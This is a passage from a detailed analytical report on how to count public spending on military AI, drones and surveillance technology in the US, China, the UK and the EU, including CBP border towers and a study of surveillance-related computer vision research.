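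The label can badly distort a comparison. The federal research programme estimates that US agencies spent $4.2 billion on AI research in 2025, 20% of it in defence. Adding the DAWG request to that total would make federal AI research look 14 times larger and raise the defence share to 94%, even though the request was mostly for drones, drone defences and the means to supply them.

### Fifteen percent of one total, four percent of another

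The Cipher Brief's opinion article states that the DAWG request makes up "nearly 15 percent of the total reconciliation". That is about right, since the $53.6 billion in mandatory money is 15.3% of the $350 billion mandatory request. But the article begins with the total budget of $1.5 trillion, and a reader could mistake the 15% for a share of that, which would imply a DAWG budget of more than $200 billion. The DAWG request is 3.8% of the full $1,450 billion request.

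Neither percentage represents a normal year's spending. The Pentagon calls both Drone Dominance and the AI infrastructure multi-year investments, and Hurst said it sought mandatory money partly to have more freedom over when to commit it. If the Pentagon spread the $53.6 billion evenly over five years, it would spend $10.7 billion a year, and comparing the full sum with another agency's annual budget would overstate the drone money fivefold. The documents don't give a schedule, so the annual figure is unknown.

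### What Congress did with the request

Hurst said the Pentagon put many of its high priorities in the mandatory request, including one-off increases and fast-changing technology. Breaking Defense called this a gamble because the midterm elections were approaching and another reconciliation law looked unlikely.

So far the gamble has failed. By August, three of the four congressional defence committees had released bills that matched the discretionary request but left out the mandatory one, Washington Technology reported. Republicans were working on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but that money was mainly for the costs of the war with Iran, especially replacing munitions.

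The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) gives DAWG $1 billion. This is 98% less than the $54.6 billion the administration wanted, but it is the full amount requested in the regular budget. The committee also provides $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the work on drone defences. It raises funding for the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, an older Army drone, from the requested $0.06 billion to $0.30 billion.

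The Senate's draft defence bill would give DAWG more money. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) drafted the bill in mid-November, with $6.2 billion for drones and drone defences. Its summary lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG and an additional $2 billion for the task force, spread across the armed services. If the $3 billion comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get $4 billion, about 18 times its 2026 funding and 7% of what the administration wanted.

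The Senate bill almost certainly contains more for drones than the $6.2 billion. The additions for DAWG and the task force account for $5 billion of that figure, and the remaining $1.2 billion is less than half the request for Collaborative Combat Aircraft alone. Comparing the Senate's $6.2 billion with the Pentagon's $74.6 billion would therefore exaggerate the cut.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises how the Pentagon divided its request. It argues that companies won't invest in new production lines based on one-time money, and that stopgap laws don't extend programmes funded through reconciliation. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into its own bill, but its total is $25 million below what the President requested for the same accounts. The money for drones and munitions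 therefore had to come from other programmes, partly by paying for warships in instalments.

The AI infrastructure request has done worse than the drone request. The procurement line that Defence Blog described had no earlier funding, and all $46.0 billion of it was mandatory, so the bills released by August contained none of it. The House committee promises "maximum support" for applied AI but doesn't give a sum. In the Senate bill, new munitions contracts, the Golden Dome missile defence programme, F-35 fighters and the additions for drones seem to account for about $61 billion of the nearly $69 billion that the committee moved. That leaves at most $8 billion for AI infrastructure, less than a fifth of the request.

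The Senate Armed Services Committee's policy bill would create a new combatant command for autonomous systems, including drones, putting them on a similar footing to cyber operations and space (Breaking Defense, 2026). At a hearing in May, Senator Joni Ernst, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, worried about the speed of the change. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes her as saying that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was designed to handle.

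Congress was still negotiating over defence spending on 23 November and had passed no final law, according to *Appropriations Update* (2026) by the lobbying firm Brumidi Group. A few days earlier, Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, had said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Rogers thought that any smaller bill would have to deal with the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget.

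The Pentagon may still find more money for drones elsewhere. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*, reported that the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its drone spending if the reconciliation bill failed. Such cuts would need support in Congress, where the House committee has just added money for older helicopters. For now, the best estimate for DAWG in fiscal 2027 is between $1 billion and $4 billion.

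### Fiscal 2026 as a baseline

Fiscal 2026 is a firmer starting point than 2027, for which there are only requests and draft bills. Congress provided the Pentagon with $1,009.1 billion for 2026, of which $857.6 billion was discretionary and $151.5 billion came from the reconciliation law of July 2025. The $16.5 billion request for autonomous systems and drone defences, if fully funded, would have been 1.6% of that total. The comparable share of the 2027 request is 5.1%.

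But the 2026 request is a poor guide to what those programmes received. The Pentagon wrote it expecting the reconciliation law to cover certain items, and the law covered somewhat different ones. The department reported $26.6 billion in shortfalls from the mismatch, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

The July 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon $156.2 billion, but the part for AI and autonomy is hard to add up. Regular spending bills come with tables that assign each sum to a numbered budget line. This law instead funded broad purposes and particular weapons, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress didn't publish the usual statement linking each provision to a budget line. The 2026 spending tables fill part of the gap with a column for the mandatory money that the Pentagon had assigned to specific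 lines in its first spending plan. Brackets in that column mark expected amounts that the Pentagon hadn't yet reported to Congress in that detail. These amounts could change, but they are closer to real spending than a request is.

Science and technology received $6.2 billion of the mandatory money in 2026, but that covers every field from hypersonic missiles to batteries, with no separate figure for AI. The federal research programme's tables list a 2026 defence request of $636 million for AI research alone. The Pentagon requested more than three times as much, $2.2 billion, for AI research in 2027, but the two figures may rest on different definitions of AI research, which could account for some of the apparent growth.

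The most reliable figure for 2026 is therefore the $225.9 million for DAWG, which covers only a small part of the Pentagon's work on drones. Even after Congress provides money, it can take a long time to reach a contract. The Senate committee found that almost a year after the July 2025 law passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money it received under that law.

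## Counting military AI and robotics in other countries

China publishes no figure for its military AI spending, and its defence research budget is secret. The quoted estimates come mainly from researchers at CSET, who estimated a research total for 2018 and a purchasing total based on contracts from 2020. Both are now old, and CSET's newer studies of Chinese military contracts don't include a yearly total.

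### China's research spending in 2018

The 2018 estimate was partly a response to unsourced figures for China's AI spending. In July of that year VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. Jamieson didn't explain how the Air Force had arrived at these numbers, or say that they referred to government money or research. Commentators nonetheless compared the $70 billion with the Pentagon's AI research budget, and MIT Technology Review found that the figure had added to fears in Washington of losing an AI arms race.

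Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, began with the Chinese finance ministry's spending report for 2018. The report divides civilian research spending into basic research, applied research and experimental development, but does not list AI separately. For each category, they chose a programme whose projects they could examine, estimated the share of its funding that went to AI, and assumed that the same share applied to the rest of the category.

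The estimate for basic research used the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of basic research, as a model. A keyword search of its grant titles and abstracts put AI at 3.1% of its grant funding. The foundation's own figures for its main programme put AI at 1.2%, or 3.2% with automation included.

For applied research and development, Acharya and Arnold read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programmes, which described 594 sub-projects. Under a strict rule, a description had to mention AI, intelligent systems or a method such as neural networks, and 22 sub-projects qualified. Under a generous rule, mentions of "smart" systems, autonomy or robotics also counted, and 85 qualified. The calls gave no budgets for sub-projects, so Acharya and Arnold split each programme's money equally among its sub-projects. AI's share of the money was then 3% under the strict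 rule and 13% under the generous one. They lowered the 13% to 10% because many of the extra sub-projects probably spent heavily on hardware and little on AI.

The military estimate involved more guessing. The ministry reported $44.8 billion of science and technology spending without saying what it was for. To get an upper limit, Acharya and Arnold treated all of it as military, though they considered this highly unlikely, and counted about 60% of it as research. They then assumed that between 1% and 10% of that research spending went to AI.

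| Government research in 2018 | Total | Assumed AI share | AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian, basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Civilian, applied and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defence | up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| Sum | up to $90 billion | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold attach "very low certainty" to the sum and ask readers to treat it as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They are more confident that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. The table supports this, since even $20 billion would have been more than a fifth of all government research spending, civilian and military.

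A second conclusion people drew from the study is much weaker. MIT Technology Review wrote that most of China's AI money seemed to go to non-military research, while the United States planned to give most of its own to defence. But Acharya and Arnold had no data on AI's share of China's defence research, so they assumed it was similar to AI's share of civilian research. Since at least 70% of the research money in their table is civilian, this assumption made the AI money mostly civilian too. Their ranges even allow the opposite result. If civilian AI research was at its minimum of $1.7 billion and defence AI research at its maximum of $2.7 billion, the military had 61% of the total. MIT Technology Review later reworded its article to describe the military estimate more cautiously.

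The table leaves out China's state-backed guidance funds. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds with a plausible connection to AI and combined targets of $628 billion. Reports suggested that guidance funds in general had raised no more than a third of their targets. If the 48 funds raised a third of theirs and invested a fifth of that capital each year, which would be fast for such funds, they invested about $40 billion in 2018. Under generous assumptions about AI's share, $2 billion to $8 billion of that went to AI. The companies that received the money probably spent only a fraction of it on research.

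### What the Chinese military bought in 2020

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) counted purchases instead of research. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), its research institutes and China's state-owned defence companies publish notices when they award contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues searched the names of 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020 for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 matches. They excluded 180 that had little to do with AI, such as those in which "learning" meant military education. The remaining 343 were 1.9% of all the contracts searched.

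To convert the 1.9% into dollars, CSET estimated China's military equipment budget. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and equipment had taken 41% of the budget in 2017, the last year with a breakdown. That gives about $86 billion for equipment, 1.9% of which is $1.6 billion. CSET presents this as the minimum the PLA spends on AI each year.

The 1.9% may not be a floor for AI's share of spending, because it is a share of the number of contracts, not of their value. The 205 AI contracts with a stated price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million. If AI contracts are smaller than the average equipment contract, AI's share of the money is below 1.9%. Fedasiuk and colleagues call their figure a floor because the sample lacks secret contracts, which probably include the most expensive AI projects, and because much AI spending is on research instead of finished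 equipment. Counting contracts instead of money may therefore make the estimate too high, while these omissions make it too low, and the public data aren't enough to tell which error is larger.

The estimate also depends on which contracts are sampled. State-owned companies, regional commands and research institutes awarded most of the contracts in the dataset. Among contracts from the PLA's five main service branches, about one in 20 was for AI. Applying 5% to the same $86 billion would give $4.3 billion a year. Adding up the AI contracts with a stated price gives a much lower figure, about $49 million over eight months.

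Fedasiuk and colleagues concluded that China's military AI spending was probably on par with America's. They put Chinese spending between $1.6 billion, their own estimate, and $2.7 billion, Acharya and Arnold's upper limit for defence research. For the United States, they cite estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems. The Chinese count includes such systems (121 of the 343 contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles), so the closest American equivalent is the sum of the two ranges, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Most of the Chinese range is below that. Lower prices in China may close part of the gap.

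Another 63 of the contracts, nearly a fifth of the sample, were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, so they overlap with surveillance technology.

### Newer notices, and why they are harder to use

The best recent count of Chinese purchases is by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They used keywords and a language model to identify 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 2,090 included a value, for a total of $535.5 million, or roughly $270 million a year. If the other notices had the same average value, the two-year total would be about $730 million.

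The $535.5 million is a sum of stated contract values, so it involves far less guesswork than the older $1.6 billion. But it certainly understates total military AI spending, because it excludes secret contracts and some notices from the first four months of 2023 are missing. The average contract was worth about $256,000, close to the 2020 average, so the public notices still seem to cover many small purchases and few, if any, large programmes.

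The notices allow a rough check on growth. McFaul and colleagues compared May to December 2023 with the same months of 2024 and found that the number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or about 20% (they give 16%), while their value rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, or 12.5%. The notices don't show whether secret spending grew faster.

Another CSET study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was experimenting. None was for a major weapon system. A request is weaker evidence of spending than an award, because the PLA may never find a supplier. Some requests were for tools to recognise people by their faces or their walk, and some of the surveillance tools seemed meant for use inside China, so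 these requests also overlap with surveillance spending.

Other researchers can't easily check this work. Probasco and colleagues say the requests they studied are no longer online, and they don't cite individual documents, partly because the material is sensitive. A reader who doubts how they classified a request has to contact them. By contrast, CSET put the contract data behind *Harnessed Lightning* online, where anyone could repeat the search with different keywords.

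China has been restricting military information more generally. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, describes rules that China's internet regulator issued in February 2025. They ban people from publishing undisclosed information about defence technology and the defence industry, among other subjects. The PLA has also withdrawn its air force and navy newspapers from public access. Morris doesn't discuss procurement notices, so it's unclear whether the rules explain why the requests disappeared.

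The PLA still publishes some notices. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite several from 2025, including a military laboratory's request for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, whose export to China the United States restricts. They have found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026, but they also say that public notices don't support comprehensive claims about how far the PLA has adopted AI. For China, then, researchers can document a few hundred million dollars a year of public contracts. A total in the low billions was a reasonable guess for around 2020, but today's total is unknown.

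### The United Kingdom

Britain publishes much more. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) covers £298 billion over the financial years 2026/27 to 2029/30. Its summary contains four items related to AI or autonomy.

| Item | Four-year sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous systems | over £5 billion | Drones, uncrewed boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
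| Digital Targeting Web | £1.8 billion | Links between sensors, commanders and weapons, using AI software |
| UK Defence Innovation | £1.6 billion | Developing and adopting new technology, including AI and quantum |
| Taskforce RAID and Project FRONTIER | £200 million | An AI investment fund and a project listed alongside it |

The four add up to £8.6 billion, or 2.9% of the £298 billion total, but some money may be counted twice. The £200 million could be part of the innovation budget. The £5 billion includes money for Project ASGARD, an AI targeting system for the Army, which may overlap with the Digital Targeting Web. Only the £200 million is clearly meant mainly for AI, and it is less than 0.1% of the total.

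The autonomy money is mostly for military robotics. About £1.5 billion goes to the Navy's mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and £1.6 billion to Army drones and ASGARD. According to the UK Government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, the purchases include uncrewed vessels that hunt submarines, cheap attack drones, and up to 24 armed drones that would fly with Apache helicopters by 2030. The Army would replace its Watchkeeper aircraft with up to 24 surveillance drones, which also count as surveillance technology. As in the United States, the government doesn't say how much of the price of these machines is for AI.

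The £5 billion is 1.7% of the four-year defence total. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 request for autonomous systems was about 1.3% of the money that Congress provided that year, so Britain appears to put a similar share of its defence budget into such systems, although the two countries may define them differently. The British programme is far smaller in absolute terms, at £1.25 billion a year (about $1.7 billion) if the ministry spreads it evenly. Janes' *UK DIP 2026* (2026) puts the capital part of the plan, which includes equipment, at £125 billion, and autonomy's share would rise to about 4% if measured against that smaller total.

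Some of this money is easy to count twice, because the government announced a different £5 billion a year earlier. The UK Government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation* describes that package, which combined autonomous systems with laser weapons. A parliamentary question requesting a breakdown up to 2028/29, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2025), put the autonomy part at £4 billion. The 2026 plan covers most of the same period, so adding the two announcements would give more than £9 billion for autonomy, with much of it probably counted twice. Even in 2025, the government described only "more than £2 billion" of the autonomy money as new.

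British military AI spending is harder to compare with civilian AI spending. The $454 million of British AI contracts that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 may include some military purchases. The drone budget is several times larger but is mostly for machines, so dividing one figure by the other would not give the military share of British AI spending.

The plan is also a statement of intent. In its foreword, the defence secretary complains that the previous government announced many projects with too little funding or none. The ministry must now report to Parliament each year on progress and changes to the plan. The first report, due by July 2027, should give outsiders a first chance to compare the £5 billion with what the armed forces have bought.

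### The European Union and its members

The European Union has made it unusually easy to separate military from civilian research. By law, Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, focuses exclusively on civilian applications. Military projects have a separate European Defence Fund, which received just under €8 billion for the same period under its 2021 founding regulation. About a third was for research and the rest for developing equipment. Neither programme's budget is specific to AI, but anyone counting AI projects can class each one as civilian or military by the programme that funded it.

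In July 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening this separation in the next Horizon Europe, which would run from 2028 to 2034. The programme could then support "dual-use" research, which has both civilian and military applications. For instance, a grant might fund software that steers drones through smoke, which could help both firefighters and soldiers. Researchers would have to read each project to classify it, as they already do with American grants.

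The EU's defence fund averages €1.1 billion a year, which is 0.3% of 2025 defence spending in the EU. Chatham House, a London research institute, puts that spending at about €381 billion, nearly double the level of a decade earlier. A growing share goes to new technology, including AI, but Chatham House doesn't say how much. Most European military AI spending is therefore inside national budgets, and a count based on the EU's own programmes would miss it.

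Wartime purchases can also make a country's planned AI budget a poor guide to its spending on robotics. The UK government says Ukraine uses about 200,000 drones a month. At an illustrative price of $500 each, Ukraine would use $1.2 billion worth of drones a year, not far below what Britain plans to spend on autonomous systems of every kind.

### Private investment in defence technology

Private investors have been putting more money into military technology. Chatham House reports that private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, driven by large deals for AI and drone companies. By some estimates, venture-backed startups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October, more than double the total for 2024. Both figures cover all defence technology, so neither shows how much went to AI.

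Adding these sums to government budgets would count some spending twice, because governments are the main customers for military AI. Suppose investors put $100 million into a drone company, which uses it to design a drone and build a factory. The army then buys $150 million of the drones, at a price that covers those costs. Adding the investment to the purchase gives $250 million, which counts the $100 million spent on the design and the factory twice.

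If investors pay for $100 million of work on military drones that the army never orders, a count of government spending misses it. Adding the total that companies raise from investors wouldn't correct the count, because companies may hold the money for years before spending it, and nobody knows in advance which of them will win contracts.

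## Counting surveillance technology

Spending on surveillance is harder to count than spending on military AI because no single ministry pays for it. Police forces, border agencies, city governments and intelligence services buy their own systems and seldom label them as AI. A city may buy face recognition as one item in a "smart city" contract that also covers traffic lights. Intelligence services keep most of their purchases secret. The available evidence comes from purchase records, budgets and, less directly, research papers.

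### Chinese police contracts

The largest set of purchase records is Chinese. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched 2,997,105 contracts that Chinese governments at all levels issued between 2013 and 2019. They compiled a list of 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial-recognition AI and found 28,023 contracts between those companies and public security bodies, which include police departments, border control, domestic security offices and "smart city" units.

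*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), an earlier study of the same records, counts 410,510 public security contracts in total, so facial-recognition companies took part in about 7% of them.

That 7% is a share of contracts, not of money, and a contract counts as AI if the seller is on a list of companies, whatever the product. The list includes hardware makers such as Hikvision, so a police order for ordinary cameras could count as AI, while face recognition bought through a general contractor that wasn't on the list would be missed.

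Beraja and colleagues wanted to know why local governments buy facial recognition and whether it works as a means of political control, not how much they spend on it. They matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China, drawn from a global database of news events, to the contracts by place and date. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

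Something else, such as fast local growth, could cause both unrest and purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather to predict unrest. A thunderstorm can affect whether a protest takes place on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, but it gives the police no direct reason to buy software. Using only the differences in unrest that the weather predicted, they found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. They also found that weather that usually brings unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition.

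These results show that a count of AI contracts misses related costs and benefits, such as camera purchases and changes in staffing. After unrest, the same police agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, which the software needs. Agencies that had bought more AI later hired fewer police, and more of those they did hire were for skilled desk jobs. Purchases also jump after local unrest, so one year's figure for one city is a poor guide to its normal spending.

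Police money also pays for some civilian AI. Companies that got their first police contract after unusually high unrest released about ten more software products within two years, a rise of 49%, and some of those products were for commercial customers.

Besides money, the companies receive access to government data. One police contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images, and a company that runs such a system can use the images to train its software. Beraja and colleagues tested whether this access matters by comparing police contracts in prefectures with many and few cameras per resident. Companies with contracts in prefectures with more cameras per resident released about two more commercial products over three years. Access to government data is therefore valuable to companies, but the procurement records don't include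 its value.

### ChinaFile's count in renminbi

ChinaFile, the Asia Society's online magazine, did add up money. Its researchers searched a government procurement website for notices posted between June 2004 and May 2020. They looked for notices that contained a surveillance-related term and whose buyer either monitors the public as part of its job or oversees a body that does. They found 76,375, of which 22,061 announced a winning bidder.

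ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* reports 14.3 billion renminbi (about $2.1 billion) of purchases whose notices mentioned Sharp Eyes, a national programme for monitoring public spaces. Purchases of facial recognition came to 8.6 billion renminbi (about $1.3 billion). Some facial-recognition notices also mention Sharp Eyes, so adding the two sums would count some money twice.

Sharp Eyes began in 2015. If the 14.3 billion covers about five years, spending averaged roughly $0.4 billion a year. The average over all 16 years of notices would be far lower, but it would hide the growth. The yearly number of surveillance notices rose by nearly 1,900% between 2010 and 2019, according to ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways*.

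Most of this money doesn't appear in the central government's budget, because local governments do most of the buying. Central subsidies for Sharp Eyes projects came to 3.1 billion renminbi between 2015 and the end of 2017 ($463 million, which ChinaFile mistakenly gives as $463,000).

ChinaFile also compared surveillance with other local spending in 2018. Zhoukou, a city of 11 million people, spent 270 million renminbi on surveillance, almost as much as its education budget. Fengtai, a Beijing district of 2 million people, spent 127 million on surveillance, while its education commission spent nearly 6 billion. Fengtai's surveillance spending was smaller relative to education but larger per resident, at about 64 renminbi compared with Zhoukou's 25. Zhoukou's education budget was also only about 25 renminbi per resident, too little to pay for all the city's schools, so it probably covers just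 one level of government. The comparison with education therefore reflects how Chinese budgets divide up schooling more than it reflects surveillance spending.

The totals are almost certainly too low. Only 176 of the notices came from Xinjiang, where the authorities were building an especially extensive surveillance system, and ChinaFile thinks that officials deleted some notices after news reports about them. The New York Times' *China's expanding surveillance state* (2022), which used the ChinaFile documents, also found that agencies often take such pages down quickly. Listed budgets can also omit what private partners pay. Shawan county in Xinjiang listed a budget of zero for one project because a public-private partnership was to pay the estimated 105 million renminbi. The totals also leave out about 3,100 notices for software that monitors online opinion, which ChinaFile kept as a separate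 set and describes in *Message Control*.

Other errors inflate the count. One purchase can produce several notices. The Chinese word *ping'an* is part of the name of the Safe Cities surveillance programme, but it also means "peaceful" and occurs in many place names. ChinaFile used narrower terms for its city comparisons to avoid false matches. Even a correctly identified purchase can include items that aren't for surveillance. Shawan's planners, for example, suggested putting street lights and advertising screens on the camera posts to save money.

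### Border technology in the United States

American border spending is much better documented, though the law itself gives little detail. Section 90004 of the *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), the July 2025 reconciliation law, gave US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) $6.168 billion to spend by September 2029. An earlier bill had set aside $2.766 billion for surveillance technology and $673 million for biometric checks on people entering or leaving the country, but the final law replaced these separate amounts with a list of eight purposes for the whole sum.

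AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises the section as $6.168 billion for "AI and innovative technologies". This greatly overstates the amount for such technologies, because the section's eight purposes include new aircraft, initial screening of unaccompanied children, and events to commemorate border security.

CBP (2026) drew up a spending plan in April that gives the missing detail. These are the lines in it that best fit the definition of surveillance technology.

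| Planned use | All years, millions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 only |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance towers and their cloud computing | 1,350 | 880 |
| Mobile surveillance units | 175 | 69 |
| Ground detection systems | 554 | 205 |
| Biometric entry and exit checks | 369 | 100 |
| Drones | 433 | 433 |
| Sum | 2,881 | 1,687 |

The sum is 47% of the $6.168 billion. It leaves out cargo scanners, tunnel detection, radio equipment, counter-drone defences and crewed aircraft, though some of those aircraft carry surveillance sensors. CBP's drones are counted only here, because CBP buys them and the Pentagon's drone figures don't include them. The Pentagon's own surveillance aircraft are already in the military count. CT Strategies (2026), a consultancy, notes that the MQ-9, the same type that the Air Force flies as the Reaper, dominates CBP's fleet.

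A keyword search is a misleading way to estimate how much of the $2.9 billion is for AI. The plan's only line that names algorithms is $70 million for "NII Algorithm Development", and NII is the equipment that scans vehicles and cargo for drugs. A search for "algorithm" would therefore count AI used to inspect cargo but leave out the towers used to watch people.

The towers do contain AI, because the law requires it. CBP can't use the money for towers on the Mexican or Canadian border unless it has tested and accepted them as "autonomous". The law defines this as using AI, computer vision "or other algorithms" to detect, classify and track things in real time, and to adjust without constant human control. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) describes how such towers scan an area, analyse what they detect and alert agents to anything suspicious.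 CBP is adding 95 such towers.

On that basis, the $1.35 billion for towers and their computing is the clearest sum for AI surveillance in the plan. But it also covers steel, cameras, radar and installation, and CBP doesn't price the software separately, just as the Pentagon doesn't for its drones. Some of the ground sensors use AI too. Santana reports that Sintela, a CBP contractor, lays fibre-optic cables that detect movement, and that AI analyses the data.

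The plan is firmer than a budget request, but it isn't a record of contracts, and planned and contracted sums can differ widely. According to Defense Daily's *CBP Plans To Spend $1.8 Billion On New Border Surveillance Towers*, a tower programme worth up to $1.8 billion began with orders of $67.8 million to Advanced Technology Systems Company, General Dynamics and Elbit America. Those first orders were under 4% of the programme's maximum value.

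Sorting the money by company wouldn't help much either. The Intercept (2025) reports that Anduril started by selling surveillance towers to CBP and has since become a full military contractor. Its total government income would therefore include both border surveillance and weapons.

### Surveillance inside the wall budget

The same law funds a border wall, on which CBP plans to spend $46.4 billion. Officials call it a "smart wall" because it combines barriers with cameras, sensors and towers. More than 90% of the money is for steel barriers and floating buoy barriers, so counting the whole sum as AI surveillance would greatly overstate surveillance spending.

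Leaving out the whole wall budget is also wrong. The plan has $4.1 billion for "system attributes" along existing barriers. The Texas Tribune reports that one $1.7 billion contract for the Big Bend region of Texas covers 17 miles of vehicle barriers and patrol roads, plus 205 miles of "system attributes". A CBP spokesperson described these attributes as a mix of patrol roads and surveillance technology, but didn't say how much of the money was for roads. Another ten contracts also combine barriers and technology, and HSToday's *DHS, CBP Invest $4.5B in Next Phase of Smart Wall Construction* puts their total at about $4.5 billion. The wall budget could include billions of dollars of surveillance equipment, or much less.

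Biometric Update's *Congress opens $69.5 billion pipeline for border tech, biometric expansion* reports that the *Secure America Act*, which became law on 10 June 2026, gives CBP another $3.45 billion for border security, technology and screening. The law again sets no separate amount for biometric systems. If CBP divided this money as it divided the first $6.168 billion, about $1.6 billion would go to the kinds of equipment in the table. This figure is only illustrative, because CBP may have different priorities now that it has ordered many towers.

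The regular budget is also moving towards AI. Under the 2026 homeland security funding law, CBP can spend its border assets and infrastructure money on surveillance systems only if they are autonomous, according to Biometric Update. More of the surveillance equipment that CBP buys will therefore contain AI, even if the total stays the same, and a count of "AI surveillance" will rise faster than surveillance itself.

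The results of this spending are also uncertain. In 2011 the Obama administration cancelled an earlier "virtual wall" of radars, sensors and cameras after delays, technical faults and cost overruns. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Santana that it wanted a more robust evaluation of the new technology to avoid a repeat. CBP says the technology lets agents spend their time in the field instead of watching screens.

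### When "surveillance" doesn't mean watching people

Searching budgets for the word "surveillance" can miss relevant spending and include unrelated spending. The search would miss the Big Bend contract if the contract's description mentioned only a border wall. A British government package of October 2026 includes money for biological surveillance, which means watching for disease outbreaks, and a careless count would group that money with spending on police cameras.

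The same technology can also serve different purposes. *The use of smart surveillance technologies for suicide prevention in public spaces*, a survey of British professionals, covers AI systems that detect when someone enters a dangerous area, such as "virtual fences" that raise an alarm when a person crosses an invisible line. A border agency could use almost identical software to detect migrants. Whether a purchase counts as surveillance therefore depends on the buyer and the use, which a product description may not include.

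### What 90% of computer vision papers do

Spending is so hard to trace that people sometimes cite figures about research instead. The best known come from *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), a study of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. The study covers more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

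The study has two parts, which use different methods. In the first, six researchers closely read 100 papers and 100 patents from the 2010s and recorded what kind of data each technology was for. Of these, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. A Nature Asia press release (2025) gives the same figures for the *Nature* version. Only 1% of each dealt solely with non-human data. The rest referred to "objects" or "images" without saying whether these included people.

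The 90% includes several kinds of research. About 35% of the papers were about parts of the body, most often faces, 36% were about whole bodies, and another 18% analysed "human spaces", such as homes, offices and roads. A method that helps a car recognise the edge of the road could count as analysing human spaces, and one that makes it brake for pedestrians could count as research on whole bodies. Both could also help police follow someone down a street, but road safety may be the only reason anyone paid for the research.

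Kalluri and colleagues have a serious case for coding so broadly. They follow scholars who define surveillance as gathering or attending to data that can be connected to other people. On this view, the possibility of being watched is enough to make people afraid and change what they say, so a technology that makes watching possible matters whatever its inventor intended. They also relied on what the papers and patents state or show, so the inventors knew about the uses they recorded. They looked for technologies that kept all data under the control of the person it described, and found none.

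The researchers also argue that the language of the field hides surveillance. One paper explicitly used the term "objects" for human body parts as well as things. Another was described as work on classifying objects and never mentioned humans in its text, but the tiny print in a figure showed that its classes included "person" and "people". Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, said in a statement from Trinity College Dublin that people generally assume only a small portion of computer vision research is harmful, whereas the study found "pervasive and normalised surveillance".

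This is a good argument that computer vision is widely usable for surveillance, but it doesn't show that 90% of the work was done for that purpose, and it shows even less about who funded the research.

### The word list behind the fivefold rise

The second part of the study is automated and weaker than the first. Kalluri and colleagues counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one of 57 words or phrases. Some, such as "facial recognition" and "prisoner", are reasonable signs of surveillance. But the preprint's list also includes "hand", "office", "man", "purchase" and "recommend", so a patent could be counted just for containing the phrase "on the other hand".

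The researchers checked each word by reading ten randomly chosen patents that contained it. They dropped words that were unreliable, such as "store", which often refers to computer memory. Ten patents are enough to catch a word that is usually irrelevant, but too few to measure how often a word is irrelevant.

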